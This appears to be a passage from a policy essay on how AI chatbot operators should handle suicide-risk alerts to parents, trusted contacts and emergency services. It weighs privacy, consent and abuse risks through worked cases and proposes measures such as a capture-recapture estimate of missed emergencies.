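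### What the user sees

The user should hear about an alert before the recipient does. She can then correct a mistake, contact the recipient herself or explain why alerting that person would be unsafe. OpenAI's Trusted Contact already warns the user first, and according to OpenAI's help page, there will be no review or alert without this warning.

Someone determined to die could also respond to a warning by closing the app or acting sooner. A reviewer should be able to delay the warning when it would add to an immediate danger, but should record the reason and tell the user afterwards. If reviewers use this exception often, users will stop believing the promise to tell them first.

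Users also need a page where they can see and challenge past flags, but a violent partner who picks up the phone could read it. The operator could put the page behind a separate password and leave out any sign that an alert was withheld.

### When the monitoring ends

Driscoll and colleagues favour monitoring that stops unless someone renews it over monitoring that continues until someone objects. In their proposal, a child has privacy by default, and a parent who wants to see more must give a purpose and a time limit. The child hears about any increase in monitoring, and the parent's access returns to the minimum when the concern has passed.

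Under ChatGPT's rules, the clearest end point is adulthood, when the link to the parent ends. Both people receive a notice, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A daughter who was in crisis at seventeen may still be in crisis a week after she turns 18, so this would be a good time to offer her a Trusted Contact, who could be the same parent if she wishes.

For younger users, a review every six months would give the family a regular chance to reduce the monitoring. But monitoring could end just before a relapse, so the operator should tell both the parents and the child the end date well in advance. That way, no parent relies on alerts that have stopped.

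### A graded response

A monitor that can only send an alert or stay silent will often do too much or too little. Five steps give it more choice:

1. *Support within the chat.* The chatbot listens, asks about safety and offers a crisis line. Signs of distress are enough to justify this, because the user can ignore it.
2. *A prompt to the user.* The chatbot encourages her to contact someone and offers to help write the message. The justification is that another person can do things a chatbot can't, such as sit with her, and she still decides whether to ask.
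3. *A contact the user chose.* A reviewer sees a serious concern and the operator alerts that person. Her earlier consent justifies the step.
4. *A parent.* For a child, parental responsibility can take the place of full consent if the danger is serious and nothing suggests that the parent would make it worse. This step doesn't apply to adults.
5. *Emergency services.* The danger to life must be credible and immediate, and milder steps must have failed or be too slow.

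Someone who has already taken an overdose needs the fifth step at once. In other cases, the operator has to ask whether a more intrusive step adds enough good to make up for the harm it adds. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in danger, *G* the good a step does if she is, and *H* the harm it does either way. The more intrusive step is better when

*p* × (*G* of the intrusive step − *G* of the milder step) > *H* of the intrusive step − *H* of the milder step

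In an invented example, alerting a girl's aunt does 10 units of good and 1 of harm, while alerting her father does 14 of good and 3 of harm. Alerting the father is better only if *p* is above 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent. But if he is violent, alerting him might do only 2 units of good. Alerting the aunt would then do more good and less harm, so it would be better at any value of *p*. A system that contacts a parent whenever it is sure enough of the danger will therefore choose the worse option for this girl when it is most certain that she needs help.

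### A 14-year-old with a violent father

Suppose this girl writes that she can't go on, and that her father will beat her if he hears about it. The chatbot keeps talking to her, gives her a crisis line and asks which adult it would be safe to tell. Her father is the parent linked to her account, so a reviewer blocks the alert to him and contacts the aunt she listed months ago. If she listed nobody, the reviewer contacts a crisis service or child protection. If she has taken pills, the reviewer calls an ambulance, even though her father will probably find out, and warns the dispatcher about him.

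Some teenagers would learn to claim falsely that their father is violent. But the claim changes only who is told about the danger, so a girl who lies still gets a call from her aunt or a visit from a social worker. An innocent father may then have to answer questions from child protection, which is a real harm, but a smaller one than sending a violent father to his daughter's room.

ChatGPT supports little of this, because OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian and offers Trusted Contact only to adults.

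The design fails if she never mentions the violence, and children in violent homes often learn not to. The alert to her father would then look correct to everyone who handled it. An operator could privately ask every teenager, soon after the accounts are linked and again later, whether anyone at home would be unsafe to tell, though some would still be too frightened to answer.

### A 17-year-old with a private identity

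A 17-year-old boy has spent several weeks asking a chatbot how he would know whether he is gay. His parents would be angry if they found out. He isn't in danger, so the monitor should do nothing. But a weekly list of topics would reveal his questions to his parents, as would an alert about "sensitive subjects" that they had switched on. The limits that parents can't change should therefore cover sexuality and gender.

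One expert in the companion study suggested that a chatbot could respond to such subjects by asking, "What does your family think?" The aim was to support the young person without setting him against parents who might react badly. A boy who has already decided not to tell them may hear the question as pressure, so it would be safer for the chatbot to wait until he mentions them.

Then one night he writes that he would rather die than have them know. The chatbot should encourage him to reach out to someone, and a reviewer who sees a serious concern should contact an adult he has chosen before contacting his parents. His age and the reason for his despair both strengthen the case for that order. If the danger is immediate and no one else answers, the reviewer may have to alert his mother, saying only that he is at risk and needs company.

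Even that alert may expose him. She will ask what is wrong, and he will have to lie or come out to her while he is in crisis. He could die if the monitor withholds the alert, so the design can reduce this harm but not remove it.

### An adult who refuses contact

A 40-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has the means to kill himself, will do it tonight and doesn't want anyone told. The chatbot should try to keep him talking and offer him a human crisis worker while a reviewer assesses how specific his plan is. If the plan seems credible, the reviewer should call emergency services. The argument for briefly stopping someone whose judgement may be impaired justifies this call, but it doesn't justify watching him more closely for the next year. The responders need only his location, the method and the time, not the rest of his conversations.

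His refusal matters more when the danger is less immediate. If he had written that he often thinks about death but has no plan to act and wants no one involved, the operator should offer help and accept his answer.

The man may also have named his brother as a contact in the spring but now tell the chatbot not to involve him. An operator could let users choose a delay like the one the gambler arranged with his sister, so that removing a contact takes effect only after a day or two. If the man hasn't chosen a delay, the operator should treat his refusal as withdrawing consent, and would need the much stronger justification required for an emergency call before contacting his brother.

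This case exposes the most weaknesses. The operator may have only an IP address, which can point to the wrong house. The responders may be armed police who frighten or hurt him. He might have considered his decision for years and be competent to make it, but no reviewer could establish that from a chat. If he survives, he may stop telling chatbots the truth.

### What an operator should measure and publish

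All three cases assume that the monitor noticed the danger. Outsiders can't judge how often it does, or what it costs other users, unless the operator collects and publishes figures such as these:

| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Alerts by trigger, recipient and age group | Count them, and count those that reviewers stopped |
| Share of alerts that were right | Ask both the recipient and the user some weeks later |
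| Delay | Time from the user's message to the alert, including the slowest cases |
| Harm after an alert | Ask users in confidence about punishment, violence and lost trust |
| Unequal errors | Test the same messages with only the words about identity changed |
| Other uses of the data | Count police requests, staff access and any transfers |
| Missed emergencies | Compare alerts with emergencies known from another source |
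| Lost disclosure | Randomly vary when users receive reminders about alerts |

The last two are the most difficult. For missed emergencies, an operator can borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 300 users in danger in a year. Families and hospitals, with the users' permission, separately report 100 emergencies, and 60 of those people were among the 300. The monitor caught 60 per cent of the emergencies that came to light in another way. If it caught the same share of all emergencies, the total is

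flagged × reported ÷ found by both = 300 × 100 ÷ 60 = 500

and the monitor missed 200. The method assumes that people whom the monitor misses are as likely as anyone else to turn up in the other reports. Someone who hides her distress from everybody will appear in neither, so the true number is probably higher.

To measure lost disclosure, the operator should tell everyone about the alerts at the start, then remind a random half of them a few months later. Everyone in danger would still get the same response. Suppose that over the following month, 50 in every 10,000 users without a reminder write about serious distress, compared with 40 in every 10,000 with one. The reminder would then have deterred about a fifth of those who would otherwise have written. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take roughly 70,000 users in each group, which is feasible for a large chatbot company.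 The result would not include people who were already holding back before the reminder. The operator should also use a confidential survey to ask those who wrote less whether they told a friend instead, since that would not be a loss.

An independent auditor should check the figures, because an operator has every reason to choose flattering ones.
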